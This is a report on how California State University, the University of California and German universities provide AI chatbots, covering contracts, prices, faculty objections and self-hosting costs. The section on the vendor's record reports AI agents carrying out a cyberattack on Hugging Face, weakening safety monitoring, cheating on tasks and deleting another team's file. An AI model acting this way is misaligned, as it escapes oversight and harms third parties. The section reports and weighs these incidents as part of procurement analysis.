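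In February 2026, California State Assembly member Mike Fong introduced a bill that would require CSU to provide training on any AI product it deploys. CSU already provided training, but hardly any students completed it, and requiring it to offer courses would not change that. Courses also may not make people check AI output more carefully.

Staff at university tutoring centres told CalMatters that they struggled to advise students whose lecturers accused them of cheating with the same tools that CSU wanted students to learn. At San José State, the writing centre's coordinator, Seher Vora, created a form on which students describe how they used AI for an assignment. The form produces a certificate that they can hand in with their work. The centre still tells students to ask their professor when they are unsure what is allowed.

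### The petition and the replies

Two professors at San Francisco State, Martha Kenney and Martha Lincoln, started a petition against renewing the contract, and faculty delivered it to CSU's leadership in January 2026. By April it had more than 3,300 signatures, more than half from CSU students, staff or faculty, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A $17-million bet brought ChatGPT to CSU campuses*. Clark said the petition did not reflect the community's overall sentiment. The signatories were few compared with the community's 530,000 people, but those who did not sign did not necessarily favour renewal.

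Action Network's petition, *Cancel ChatGPT Edu. Invest in Humans*, first objects that ChatGPT Edu is a general-purpose chatbot that does not rely on peer-reviewed sources and is "indifferent to whether its answers are correct". The quoted claim is slightly overstated, because developers do train models to give correct answers, although the usual tests also reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argued. Kenney was more careful, telling EdSource that such chatbots are not well suited to a university's task of producing reliable knowledge with cited sources.

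Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor at the system's Maritime Academy, supported the contract and did not deny that the chatbot hallucinates. Inoue argued that concerns about hallucinations and mental health are the reason faculty should be "in the conversation, not standing outside it". The argument would be more persuasive if the contract gave faculty some influence over the model, but it gives CSU certain rights over data and a promise that its users will not permanently get less than other ChatGPT Edu customers.

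The second objection was about money. According to the petition, CSU faced $144 million in budget cuts, Sonoma State had laid off 46 faculty members, and San Francisco State had lost 615 lecturers in two years. The petition asked CSU to spend the savings on protecting jobs. Each year, the renewed contract costs about 9% of the $144 million cut. That would pay for 130 posts at an assumed $100,000 each, but it would not have solved the budget problem.

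Opponents also worried that students would learn less. Kenney told NPR that offering a chatbot that lets students take shortcuts is "cheating our students out of an education". A computer science student at San José State said she began using AI for coding assignments, found that it had become a crutch, and decided to stop. Clark answered that AI should supplement learning, and CSU does not require anyone to teach with it.

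Cancelling the contract would not have stopped students from taking shortcuts, since most were using the free version anyway. The stronger argument against it is that by buying ChatGPT, CSU endorses it. Brian Dolber, a professor at Cal State San Marcos who opposes AI in class, complained that "now our bosses are lined up against us too" (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI*). Lawsuits in California allege that ChatGPT has contributed to suicides and psychological harm, and Lincoln told EdSource that by handing it out, CSU implies that it is fine to use. CSU has since said that it will add its own mental health notices to the platform.

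The administration's main argument was equal access. Before the deal, some students paid for a better chatbot while others used the free one, and some campuses were negotiating their own contracts. San Diego State could see the split between free and paid users in its own data, because people had signed up for both kinds of account with their university email addresses. Zach Justus, who directs faculty development at Chico State, told NPR that without a system-wide licence, "You're just systematically advantaging students with more financial resources".

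The first licence narrowed this gap but did not close it, because students who could afford a paid subscription still avoided the ten-message limit. Access to AI itself does not appear to have been very unequal, though the version students used could still matter. In the survey, regular use varied by no more than five percentage points between racial and ethnic groups, and was nearly identical whether or not students' parents had been to college.

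CSU also argued that the contract protects data. Justus and Nik Janos, a colleague at Chico State, wrote that personal information and intellectual property would be less secure without such a product. The contract's terms support their claim, although the wording on de-identified data is loose. In autumn 2025, however, most of the students who used ChatGPT were not using the version the contract covers.

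The administration's remaining argument was that graduates will need AI skills at work. Many students seem to agree, some reluctantly. LAist reported that one computer science major, afraid of being left behind in the job market, wrote in the survey, "Even though I don't want to use it, I HAVE TO!" The faculty union sees the same trend as a threat, and in its contract talks it has asked for the right to opt out of new classroom technology, data protection rules and guarantees that AI will not replace its members.

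### Three more years

CSU told its faculty in May 2026 that it had renewed the contract for three years at $13 million a year. The new contract covers 675,000 users, and graduates can keep their accounts for up to a year. CSU can cancel each year if it gives notice, according to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*.

| Period | Users covered | Price | Price per user per month |
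|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 40,000 | $1.92 million | $8.00 |
| July 2025–June 2026 | 500,000 | $15 million | $2.50 |
| July 2026–June 2029 | 675,000 | $13 million a year | $1.60 |

*The three stages of CSU's contracts with OpenAI.*

California State University's *CSU AI FAQ* gives data protection as the most important reason for staying with OpenAI, followed by continuity for existing users. It adds that the closest competing offer was $8 per user per month. The University of California has since agreed to pay OpenAI $1.2 million a year, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026).

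CSU could have kept the same product for less money. The first contract allowed it to cut the number of licences by up to half on renewal and still pay $2.50 a month for each. That would have covered 250,000 people, about as many as had activated an account, for $7.5 million a year. But CSU would then have had to decide who got a licence, and it had justified the purchase by saying that everyone should have one. The extra $5.5 million a year buys access for everyone, including people who have not activated an account.

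CSU stressed that its AI advisory committee and three subcommittees had unanimously recommended renewal. This only partly answers the complaint about consultation. The committee includes students and faculty, but its unanimity is a little surprising given that 52% of faculty respondents reported negative effects from AI. Another body, set up after the launch, brings in technology companies to advise on preparing students for work. The student association's president, who is a member, told CalMatters that this body makes no final decisions on AI policy.

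On the day CSU told faculty about the renewal, its chief financial officer, Patrick Lenz, promised more training and "clear, consistent and student-centered guidance" on AI. The next day, a spokesperson had no further details. In September, Torres described a mechanical engineering student at Cal Poly Pomona whose thermal systems professor strongly encouraged using AI, while his ethics professor threatened serious academic consequences for it. CSU assures faculty that they keep full authority over their classrooms, so the promised guidance could at most set a default.

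Opponents protested at 11 campuses in April, before the renewal, according to University Times' *Artificial intelligence sees strong systemwide support*. Some also objected to OpenAI's military work. More than 250 CSU faculty, students and alumni signed the petition in the two days after the company's agreement with the US Department of Defense became public, Mills Rodrigo reported.

The protests resumed in the autumn. On 14 October 2026, members of Students for Quality Education rallied outside Chico State's administration building as part of statewide demonstrations (Vasek, 2026, *'OpenAI is a scam'*). Six days later, students at San Diego State, whose researchers had run the survey, called on CSU to cancel the contract (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*). The annual exit allowed CSU to do so before 2029. By the time of these protests,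 the faculty union's contract talks had also reached an impasse (KQED, 2026, *Faculty and Students Protest CSU Event, Demand Higher Pay and Job Security*).

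## The University of California moves to a system-wide deal

The University of California (UC) is the state's other large public system, with more than 300,000 students on ten campuses, including Berkeley and UCLA. From 2024 it left each campus to choose its own AI tools. In November 2026 it announced a deal with OpenAI that covers almost everyone, for less than a tenth of what California State pays. Faculty leaders complained that UC had not properly consulted them.

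### Campuses buy some tools and build others

UC's first agreement with OpenAI took effect on 13 June 2024. It let campuses buy ChatGPT Edu or ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, at their own expense. According to UC Procurement's *OpenAI* (2024), the agreement runs for three years, with two optional one-year renewals, and keeps prompts and responses confidential. It includes UC's data security appendix and is aligned with UC's business associate agreement, a contract that US health privacy law requires before a supplier handles patient information. UC also completed a single system-wide risk assessment of OpenAI. Most of the 28 people on the project team worked in IT, security or data analytics, and only one had a professor's title.

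The campuses then made different arrangements. UCLA announced that it would be the first university in California to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, and it later gave students Google's Gemini. UC Davis offered ChatGPT Edu to faculty and staff who named a university account to charge, but not to students. UC Santa Cruz had licensed Gemini for its staff but not its faculty by April 2026, according to the UC Academic Senate's *University Committee on Academic Computing and Communications Meeting Minutes* (2026). In September, Farzan (2026) reported in *CSU went all-in on AI* that UC still had no system-wide AI product and no mandatory AI protocols.

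Two campuses built their own tools. UC San Francisco (UCSF), which teaches only health sciences, had Versa Chat, a gateway to commercial models that staff could use with patient data. UC San Diego's TritonGPT first ran on open-weight models at the San Diego Supercomputer Center and answers questions about campus procedures, among other things.

UCSF replaced Versa Chat with ChatGPT Enterprise in 2026. The 2024 agreement had probably removed much of the reason for keeping a separate tool. A hospital campus builds a gateway largely to keep patient data under a contract it trusts, and UC now had patient data terms that covered ChatGPT. To keep Versa Chat competitive, UCSF would also have had to keep rebuilding features that OpenAI was adding to ChatGPT. This explanation is an inference from the contract terms, and cost or user demand may have mattered more.

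UCSF says its supply chain department had one week to finalise the agreement before Chancellor Sam Hawgood announced it in the annual State of the University address. The department still had to check the terms, register OpenAI as a supplier and make sure the purchase complied with UC policy. It could hardly have met that deadline without the system-wide contract.

UC is still interested in running its own AI. Four days after the OpenAI announcement, LAist's *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reported that UC and the state's community colleges were discussing expanding their in-house alternatives to save money and avoid data security risks. OpenAI's new price makes it harder to argue that these alternatives save money, at least for ordinary chatbot use.

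### What the new agreement covers

UC announced the deal on 19 November 2026. It runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 December 2027 and gives students, faculty and staff ChatGPT Edu and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It does not cover UC's hospitals and clinics. *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the $1.2 million annual fee covers only the basic models. The more advanced models require paid credits, which UC gets at a 20% discount. OpenAI also waived its Codex fee of $10 per user per month.

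The deal comes with online courses and AI workshops for employees, the Daily Bruin reported, and campuses will teach researchers how to check work that AI produces. OpenAI will also help university career centres show students how to use AI in job applications.

The most detailed account of the contract's legal terms is a Korean-language source, 송 (2026), *캘리포니아대 교수진, 12월 발효 앞둔 오픈AI 챗GPT 계약에 “현명하지 않다” 반발*. In it, Van Williams, UC's chief information officer, says that OpenAI will not use data from UC's users to improve its technology, that UC can take legal action if OpenAI causes harm, and that people at UC remain free to use other products, such as Gemini and Microsoft Copilot.

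UC's case for the deal resembled California State's. People at UC already used AI, and UC preferred that they use it under terms it had negotiated. It also argued that access was uneven. The student member of UC's governing board, a graduate student at UC Davis, said that some students had long paid for premium models while others depended on free ones. The new deal will only partly close that gap, because the advanced models still cost extra. A grant may cover credits for a student in a well-funded laboratory but probably not for a history undergraduate.

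### The faculty ask for more time

UC's governing board, the Regents, has delegated authority over instruction, admissions and degree requirements to the Academic Senate, which represents the faculty. The administration normally handles software purchases. ChatGPT is hard to place under this division because it is software that can also do much of the coursework for a degree.

The UC Academic Senate had set out its views almost a year earlier. Its *Report of the Academic Senate Workgroup on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) found that IT units had mostly led UC's response to AI, and that the faculty had done little through the Senate. It recommended that UC avoid depending on a single vendor, make AI features in research opt-in, and include open standards, joint decision-making and exit clauses in research computing partnerships. It cited OpenAI's subscription service for developers as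 an example of the closed systems that UC should rank below open ones. For teaching, it proposed a central framework within which departments could choose anything from full adoption to prohibition. The Academic Council, the Senate's executive body, endorsed the report unanimously in December 2025.

The workgroup also disputed UC's view of faculty opinion. In a 2025 survey, UC's analysts had classed 89% of faculty as "AI-engaged advocates", but only 6.85% of the people invited had responded. The workgroup pointed out that a professor can be enthusiastic about AI in research and worried about it in teaching.

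In September 2026 the administration proposed to the Regents that UC adopt tools from OpenAI or Anthropic across the system. President James Milliken's office indicated that it would consult the Senate before signing anything, according to 송. The Academic Council says it learned on 21 October that UC was pursuing a contract with OpenAI. On 30 October it wrote to Milliken to ask for a delay because of concerns about data privacy, intellectual property and the effect on students' learning. It stressed that it did not oppose AI as such or the plan to give researchers access to it.

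The Council's chair, Susannah Scott, called it "unwise" to give every student a tool that can do the work required for a degree, according to LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026). Faculty also warned that the deal could signal "endorsement" of AI use "in all courses", as The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026) reported. That would undercut lecturers who restrict it. Scott asked UC not to deploy ChatGPT for academic purposes until faculty had given their views on how to limit it in classes.

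UC went ahead 20 days after the first letter. In a second letter, on 20 November, Scott wrote that the Senate had learned of the final decision one hour before the public announcement. Scott added that Council members disagreed about the merits of the deal but were "united in our concern about the decision-making process".

In *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance*, published on 22 October 2026, the University of California Faculty Association went further and argued that AI should be "a matter of Senate authority". It complained that AI had added to faculty workloads, partly because students who relied on it in early courses were less prepared for later ones. Greg Leazer, an information studies professor at UCLA who sits on the Senate's computing committee, called the purchase a major new academic policy disguised as procurement.

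Milliken replied that providing a tool neither requires anyone to use it nor sets academic policy. He also said every campus chancellor fully supported the decision. Williams had told Scott in October that the negotiations were a chance to lower costs, strengthen protections and reach people who could not afford their own licences. A UC spokesperson said the administration had been discussing an OpenAI partnership with Senate leaders and other faculty since the spring.

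Both sides' accounts of the consultation could be accurate. An administrator may have mentioned a possible partnership in May without anyone on the Council knowing in September that UC was negotiating a purchase. UC's central technology office briefed the computing committee on security vendors, accessibility and risk assessments on 24 April 2026, but the minutes record no discussion of a system-wide purchase from OpenAI. They mention only that UC Davis had renewed its own ChatGPT contract. Talks may have started later or elsewhere, but the administration does not claim to have shown the Senate a proposed contract.

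Milliken is right about academic policy, since lecturers at UC can still ban AI in their courses. But that doesn't address the worry that students will see a free university account as an endorsement of AI use. The small Brandeis survey suggested that students already misjudge the rules, and a UC account could add to the confusion, although a clear syllabus would counter it.

The evidence on learning is too mixed to show whether the purchase was unwise. 송 cites a 2025 Harvard study in which physics students learned more from a customised AI tutor than in class, and other studies that found almost no effect. A tutor that researchers built for one physics course also differs greatly from a general chatbot that will write a student's essay on request.

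The University of Colorado agreed in February 2026 to buy ChatGPT Edu for its four campuses, but still gave the faculty more time. Hundreds of people signed a letter of dissent arguing that the rollout lacked transparency and technical oversight, according to CPR News' *CU faculty, staff and students push back against university-controlled AI rollout* (2026). In *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement* (2026), Stevens, the provost of the Boulder campus, acknowledged concerns about privacy, academic integrity and corporate influence.

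Colorado then postponed student access from the end of March until at least 14 August at the request of its Faculty Council, while faculty and staff started on schedule (Axios' *CU delays ChatGPT access for students* (2026)). Scott had asked for roughly the same arrangement. UC could have done something similar even if OpenAI's offer had been about to expire, because a university can sign a contract at a good price and open the student accounts later.

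### What the money buys

Before the UC deal, reporters at The LA Local used records requests to compare public universities' spending, and told California State's chief information officer that his system seemed to have the lowest cost per user. UC's price is far lower, but the prices are hard to compare because the universities bought different things and count their users differently.

| Buyer | Price | Who is covered | Cost per person per year | What the price includes |
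|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Davis, earlier rate | $240 a seat | Each person who requested a seat | $240 | ChatGPT Edu |
| UC Davis, after renewal | $144 a seat | Faculty and staff who requested a seat | $144 | ChatGPT Edu with 100 credits a week for advanced models, Codex and extra use |
| California State, from July 2026 | $13 million a year | 675,000 accounts | About $19 per account, or $24 per current student or employee | ChatGPT Edu; graduates keep access for up to a year |
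| Colorado, from 2026 | $2 million a year | More than 100,000 people | Just under $20 | ChatGPT Edu |
| UC, from December 2026 | $1.2 million a year | About 565,000 people | About $2 | ChatGPT Edu with basic models, and Codex without its monthly fee |

*Prices for ChatGPT at four public buyers. The costs per person for the three systems are calculated from the totals.*

California State has two figures because its contract covers more accounts than the university has current students and employees. The $13 million comes to $19 for each of the 675,000 accounts, or $24 for each of the roughly 533,000 students and employees. The $24 figure is the better comparison with UC's, which is also based on current students and employees.

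UC's figure of $2 is probably slightly too low. The 265,000 faculty and staff in Faisal's report may include people who work in the hospitals and clinics, which the deal leaves out. But even if UC had bought access for its 300,000 students alone, it would be paying only $4 each.

The UC Davis seats are the least comparable. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* announced the 40% price cut from $240 to $144. Departments bought seats only for people who had asked for them and presumably meant to use them, whereas a system-wide licence also covers people who never activate an account, and California State has many of them.

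A Davis seat also included more than the new deal does. UC Davis gave each account five queries a day to Deep Research, a feature that compiles reports from many sources, and three generated images. Users could spend their 100 weekly credits on more of these, on advanced models or on Codex. Under the new deal, UC pays separately for advanced models. At the Davis price, $1.2 million would have bought 8,333 seats, enough for about 1.5% of the people now covered.

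OpenAI seems to have set a low entry price and left itself room to earn more from heavy users. UC will spend at least $1.2 million, and the total will depend on how many credits campuses buy. Without the Codex waiver, 10,000 Codex users at $10 a month would have cost UC $1.2 million a year, as much as the whole agreement.

It is unclear how the usage limits in California State's renewed contract compare with UC's. If they are similar, California State is paying about ten times as much per person for much the same product. California State can use UC's lower price to bargain when it next decides whether to use its annual right to cancel.

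### The vendor's record and what a buyer can ask for

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, three days before UC announced its deal. In July, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI operated had launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Bonta alleged that the company had endangered the public by failing to secure its models, according to the Daily Bruin.

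By mid-October, OpenAI had also published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported. Later that month it described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

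These incidents are weak evidence about how Codex will behave on a UC student's laptop. OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and its internal systems may have given them more freedom than a customer's account does. In Gray Swan's tests of ordinary tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, so it isn't clear that a buyer would have got better-behaved agents from another company. However, UC's basic licence may not include that model. The lawsuit is more relevant to whether OpenAI can contain its agents and how soon it tells others when it fails, and a buyer can write requirements for both into a contract.

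| What a buyer could require | What is known of UC's agreement |
|---|---|
| Notice of security incidents that affect university data | The 2024 agreement includes UC's data security appendix |
| Notice of serious agent incidents elsewhere | Not known |
| Limits on what agents may do | Not known |
| Legal recourse if the vendor causes harm | Included, according to Williams; the scope is unclear |
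| Freedom to use other vendors | Included |
| A right to leave | The agreement ends after one year; any right to leave earlier is not known |

*Protections a university might seek from the vendor of an AI agent. The first row assumes that the 2024 terms still apply under the new agreement.*

Ordinary notice clauses would not cover an incident like the July attack. The 72-hour rule in California State's contract, for example, applies to unauthorised disclosures, and an attack on another company's platform might not expose any university data. A university could instead ask for notice whenever an agent built on a model it uses takes a serious unauthorised action, whoever the victim is. OpenAI already publishes such cases, so promising to tell customers promptly should add little to its work.

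Limits on agents matter more now that ChatGPT can take actions in other systems. The UC Office of the President (UCOP) lets its staff connect ChatGPT to Outlook. The email connection can search messages and draft replies, which someone must still send before they can do any harm. The calendar connection can create and change meetings and respond to invitations, so a mistake such as wrongly accepting an invitation reaches other people immediately.

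UCOP has approved ChatGPT Edu for all but the most sensitive of UC's four data levels. These levels restrict what a tool may read, but an agent can also do damage with data that is not sensitive. In Gray Swan's example, an agent deleted a file that another team needed. If a research group's agent similarly deleted a public dataset, the group could lose a month's work without breaking any confidentiality rule. A university could guard against this by requiring agents to ask before they delete or send anything, giving them accounts with few permissions, and logging their actions.

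UC's published rules are mostly about its users. The 2024 agreement requires UC to issue terms of use to all users of the service, and UC Davis' version, *UC Terms of Use for OpenAI Services*, reserves the right to refuse anyone access for any reason. A campus can use that right to cut off a careless user, but it doesn't stop an AI agent from exceeding its instructions when the user has been careful. The provost's office at Berkeley was working on guidelines for agents in April 2026, according to the UC Academic Senate's minutes.

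UC's risk assessment of OpenAI may also be out of date. UC completed it before the 2024 agreement, when the product was mainly a chatbot and two years before the attack on Hugging Face. The minutes describe a new compliance tool that will show staff whether a supplier already has an assessment they can adapt. Adapting an old assessment avoids duplicated work, but one written for a chatbot is a poor starting point for a coding agent. It is unclear whether UC assessed OpenAI again before signing in November.

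UC is in a better position if it wants to leave the agreement. The agreement lasts only a year and does not bind UC to OpenAI alone, which meets part of what the Senate's workgroup wanted from partnerships. But if another serious incident occurred in February, UC might want to suspend Codex at once and keep the chatbot. Campuses may be able to do this through their administrator settings, without a special right in the contract. They could also leave Codex off until they have rules for it, which would give the faculty some of the time they asked for. Scott wrote in the second letter that "critical questions about campus deployments remain".

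## German universities run models on their own machines

The University of California relies on a contract to control what OpenAI does with its users' data. Members of many German universities can instead use models that run in a computing centre in Göttingen. GWDG, the joint data centre of the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society, launched the service, Chat AI, in February 2024. Students and staff reach it through the Academic Cloud, a login that German universities and research institutes share. They can choose between open-weight models on GWDG's machines and commercial models that run elsewhere.

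### From the browser to the supercomputer

Supercomputers are poorly suited to running a chatbot. Researchers normally submit a job, and a scheduling program called Slurm starts it when enough processors are free. That may take hours, but chatbot users expect an answer within seconds. Computing centres also keep supercomputers well away from the open internet, because they hold research data and attract people who want free computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

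In *Chat AI*, Doosthosseini, Decker and colleagues (2024) described how GWDG got around both problems. The models and user numbers in that paper are now out of date, but Boehme (2025) described the same basic design in *Die KI-Services der GWDG*.

A student at the University of Duisburg-Essen who wants one of the local models to explain a statistical test first logs in with a university account (University of Duisburg-Essen, *Chat AI*). A web server at GWDG checks the login, attaches the student's email address and passes the request to a routing program, which sends it towards the chosen model.

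To pass the request to the supercomputer, a program on the web server keeps an encrypted connection open to one machine at the supercomputer's edge, using SSH, the standard protocol for remote logins. The key for this connection can start only one script, so an attacker who took over the web server and stole the key could not run other commands on the supercomputer unless the script had a flaw.

The script looks up which machine is running the chosen model and forwards the question to it. Slurm runs each model as an ordinary computing job, and the chosen one is normally running already. Every five seconds, a second script checks which models are active in Slurm, replaces expired jobs and starts extra copies of a model if demand is high.

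The answer returns by the same route. In the 2024 tests, its first fragment arrived after about 50 milliseconds when the system was not overloaded, and GWDG's extra steps accounted for less than half of that. Loading a large model into the memory of the GPUs, the processors that run it, can take ten minutes. GWDG therefore has to keep at least one copy of each model running, even when nobody is using it, so every model it offers occupies expensive hardware.

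### What GWDG keeps and what Microsoft receives

The student's browser, not GWDG, stores the conversation and resends the whole history with each new question. According to GWDG's *Data Privacy Notice*, the centre records the date of each request, the user's ID and the length of the request and the answer, and keeps these billing records for a year. The web server also logs technical details such as the IP address. GWDG could therefore tell that a student used Chat AI heavily before a deadline, but not what the student used it for.

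There are some exceptions. Users can upload document collections for a model to search, and GWDG keeps these until the owner deletes them. If a user switches on web search, the model writes a query based on the conversation and sends it to an outside search engine. Some models also run on the machines of research partners.

If the student picks one of OpenAI's models instead, the login and the routing program are the same, but GWDG forwards the request to Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the models run, rather than to the supercomputer. GWDG leaves out the student's identity but does not filter the text, so a lecturer who pastes in a student's name and medical note sends both to Microsoft. GWDG also forwards the earlier messages in the conversation, so a user who starts with a local model and switches halfway would probably send those too.

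GWDG's privacy notice and its *Chat AI FAQ* describe Microsoft's storage of messages slightly differently. According to the notice, Microsoft logs a request for up to 30 days only if its system flags the request as suspected misuse, and the system may be wrong. According to the FAQ, Microsoft reserves the right to store messages for up to 30 days to prevent abuse. GWDG also assures users that nobody trains models on their conversations, whichever model they choose.

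| | Local model | OpenAI model through GWDG |
|---|---|---|
| Who processes the text | GWDG | GWDG, then Microsoft |
| Who may store the conversation | Nobody except the user | Microsoft, for up to 30 days |
| Who has access | Anyone with an Academic Cloud account | The University of Göttingen, the Max Planck Society and organisations with a contract |
| Who can change the model's standing instructions | The user | Not the user |

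*Two ways of using Chat AI, leaving aside web search and uploaded document collections.*

Chat AI acts as a gateway to its commercial models. Doosthosseini and colleagues criticised gateways at other institutions for offering only limited privacy, because a third party still receives every request, but GWDG had added OpenAI's GPT-4 to its own service soon after launch. Chat AI at least shows users which models are internal and which are external. University of Bremen's *ChatAI* tells them to look for a green lock on internal models and a yellow warning on external ones.

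Whether anyone stores a conversation depends on the interface as well as on who runs the model. H-BRS, a university of applied sciences near Bonn, uses an interface operated by RWTH Aachen University to offer its members models that GWDG runs in Göttingen. This interface stores chats, but the same models can also be used through one that doesn't.

### Models that disappear after nine months

In late November 2026, GWDG's *Available Models* listed 10 local chat models and 18 external ones. The local models ranged from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from July 2024, to Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion parameters. Six of the 10 came from Alibaba. The external models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

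Chat AI doesn't offer much stability, although a common argument for self-hosting is that researchers can keep using the same version of a model, so others can repeat their work. At the February meeting recorded in GWDG's *Chat AI Community Meeting* (2026), the team announced that it had added eight local models and removed eight. By late November, only one of the eight new models was still on the list. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, both from April 2025, were still available as external models, although GWDG marked them as outdated.

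A researcher who used GLM-4.7 to code interviews in March could therefore not have repeated the analysis on Chat AI in November. But GLM-4.7 is an open-weight model, so the researcher could download the same version and run it on other hardware, provided somebody reserved GPUs for it. Nobody outside the company can do this with a closed model once the vendor retires it.

In April 2026, GWDG told users that it had to balance demands for the newest models, fast and reliable service, and long-term support. In February, it had decided not to add GLM-5, which needed twice the resources of the popular GLM-4.7, and to consider running more copies of the older model instead. Users can vote on models before the monthly meetings, which gives them more say than California State's students have over ChatGPT.

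### Users, money and limits

Chat AI grew quickly, although it is hard to tell how many people use it. By June 2024 about 9,000 people had used it, with 400 to 500 active on a typical working day. *SAIA*, a 2025 preprint by the same team, reported more than 50,000 users. *Souveräne KI-(Grund)versorgung in Deutschland* (Kunkel, September 2025) reported over 700,000 users at more than 400 institutions for all of GWDG's AI services. The last figure may be so much larger because it counts everyone with access, or users of several services.

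The local models are free for users because a federal grant pays for them. The grant, which Kunkel put at €23 million until December 2027, supports KISSKI, an AI service centre for sensitive and critical infrastructure. It covers research, training and projects in medicine and energy as well as Chat AI. In April 2025 the service had 21 GPU servers, and five people handled development, operation and support.

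Universities that rely on ChAT AI have had reason to worry about its funding. In December 2025, Academic Cloud (2025) told them that funding for the AI services was secure only until 30 June 2026, but in March 2026 Safenreider (2026) again gave December 2027 as the end of the KISSKI grant. Chat AI was still running in November 2026, but it would be risky for a university to plan a 2028 course around it.

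The commercial models have caused more immediate money problems. GWDG had subsidised them for its members, but its budget for this was limited. It therefore first kept free access only for users in Lower Saxony and the Max Planck Society, as GWDG's *Changes to Chat AI Model Availability* explains. In April 2026 it switched off Claude Opus 4.6 because demand and costs had risen sharply, according to KISSKI's *Recent News*. From 25 May it limited how much each organisation could use any external model. GWDG's *Introduction of usage restrictions for external AI models* presented this as part of turning a research project into a core service.

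Other universities can pay for external models through GWDG. Boehme's price list from April 2025 started at €250 a month, with extra charges for use above that amount. A university could set a spending cap, and once it was reached, members lost access to the external models but kept the local ones. Duisburg-Essen pays by the token (a word or part of a word) and recommends the local models to its members because they cost the university nothing.

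GWDG also limits how much people can use the local models from their own programs. An example in GWDG's *SAIA (API Management)* shows limits of ten requests a minute and 3,000 a month. That is enough for testing an idea but not for analysing 50,000 newspaper articles, so GWDG directs such work to ordinary supercomputer jobs.

### Erlangen runs short of hardware

The University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) has its own supercomputing centre, which began an experimental model service in October 2025 without dedicated funding. Eight months later, NHR@FAU (2026) reported that the centre had issued more than 200 access keys. The service handled up to a million requests and produced up to two billion tokens a day.

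The centre operates many GPUs, but grants had paid for most of its systems, and the grant rules did not allow it to reserve machines permanently for a chatbot. Researchers in Hof and Würzburg lent the service six GPUs that they had bought themselves, FAU contributed one entry-level GPU, and the centre's director temporarily paid for more. Some requests still took up to 45 minutes.

In June 2026 the centre throttled the service and withdrew many of its largest models. It decided against charging users because each new user would need a budget holder's approval, students would lose access, and somebody would have to run the billing. GWDG avoided this problem for its local models because the KISSKI grant had paid for servers to run them.

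The ten heaviest users accounted for far more of the load than the bottom 95% of keys combined. This is to be expected with agents, which may call a model hundreds of times to finish one programming task. Another centre told NHR@FAU that a handful of people using agents could take up all its hardware.

A university can also offer fewer models, which leaves more hardware for each one but gives users less choice. The list at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz includes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a large model released in September 2026, and a much smaller Qwen model for everyday work.

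### When self-hosting pays

Kunkel's slides set out a plan for 20 GPUs per 50,000 users, to run four small models and two large ones. Kunkel expected use to rise from one request per user per day to ten. Servers for all 3.6 million people at German universities would cost €18 million and last six years. For a university of 50,000 people, that works out to €250,000, or about €42,000 a year.

Kunkel budgeted €7,000 a year to run each server, based on the cost of energy, whether it had four GPUs or 16. The larger servers should need more power, so this example uses €7,000 for every four GPUs, or €35,000 a year. Each employee costs €100,000 a year, and a university would probably need at least two, since one person cannot cover holidays and illness. This brings the total to about €277,000 a year.

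The break-even number of users is this annual cost of €277,000 divided by the alternative's annual price per person. NHR@FAU mentions a $20 team seat from Anthropic, which would be $240 a year if the price is monthly. Assuming one dollar per euro, self-hosting breaks even at about 1,150 active users (277,000 ÷ 240).

| Alternative | Price per person per year | Break-even with two staff | Break-even with five staff |
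|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic team seat | $240 | 1,150 | 2,400 |
| ChatGPT Edu seat at UC Davis | $144 | 1,900 | 4,000 |
| California State's licence | $24 | 11,500 | 24,000 |
| University of California's licence | $2 | 445,000 | 1.1 million |

*People needed before self-hosting costs less than each alternative, rounded. The first two rows count people who would otherwise get a seat. The last two count everyone a licence would cover.*

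The figure in the last row is so high because each set of servers supports only 50,000 people. Each additional set costs €77,000 a year, or about €1.53 per person, which leaves less than 50 cents of the $2 to pay for staff.

Self-hosting can therefore cost a medium-sized university less than individual seats, but it can't easily match the prices that large university systems negotiate. A university that could get California State's price would need 11,500 members to break even on self-hosting, and would get weaker models. It might still prefer self-hosting to protect its data.

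Staffing affects the break-even point more than hardware does in this example. Kunkel's server budget works out at €12,500 per GPU, which looks low for the H100 chips that Chat AI uses. Doubling that budget would raise the first break-even point only from 1,150 to about 1,330 users, whereas employing five people instead of two would double the break-even point. The example also leaves out data-centre space and the work of setting up the service. Kunkel warned that turning a prototype into a production service takes more than ten times the effort.

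Sharing a service spreads the cost of staff. Kunkel's national plan would cost €4.8 million a year, or €1.33 per person, rising to about €1.76 per person with the higher power estimate. That is close to what the University of California pays for basic ChatGPT. Kunkel considered it unsustainable for every university to run its own service, and this calculation supports that view. UCSF also gave up its own tool once a system-wide contract offered an alternative.

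Renting an open-weight model from a commercial host is often cheaper than either. NHR@FAU gives the average price of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. Even if every token cost $0.40 per million, €277,000 would buy about 1.9 billion tokens a day, nearly as many as Erlangen delivers on a good day. For the models Erlangen runs, this is a fairer comparison than the one NHR@FAU made with OpenAI's top models, at $5 and $15 per million tokens, which makes the service look far more valuable. But a university that rents has to send its data to another company again.

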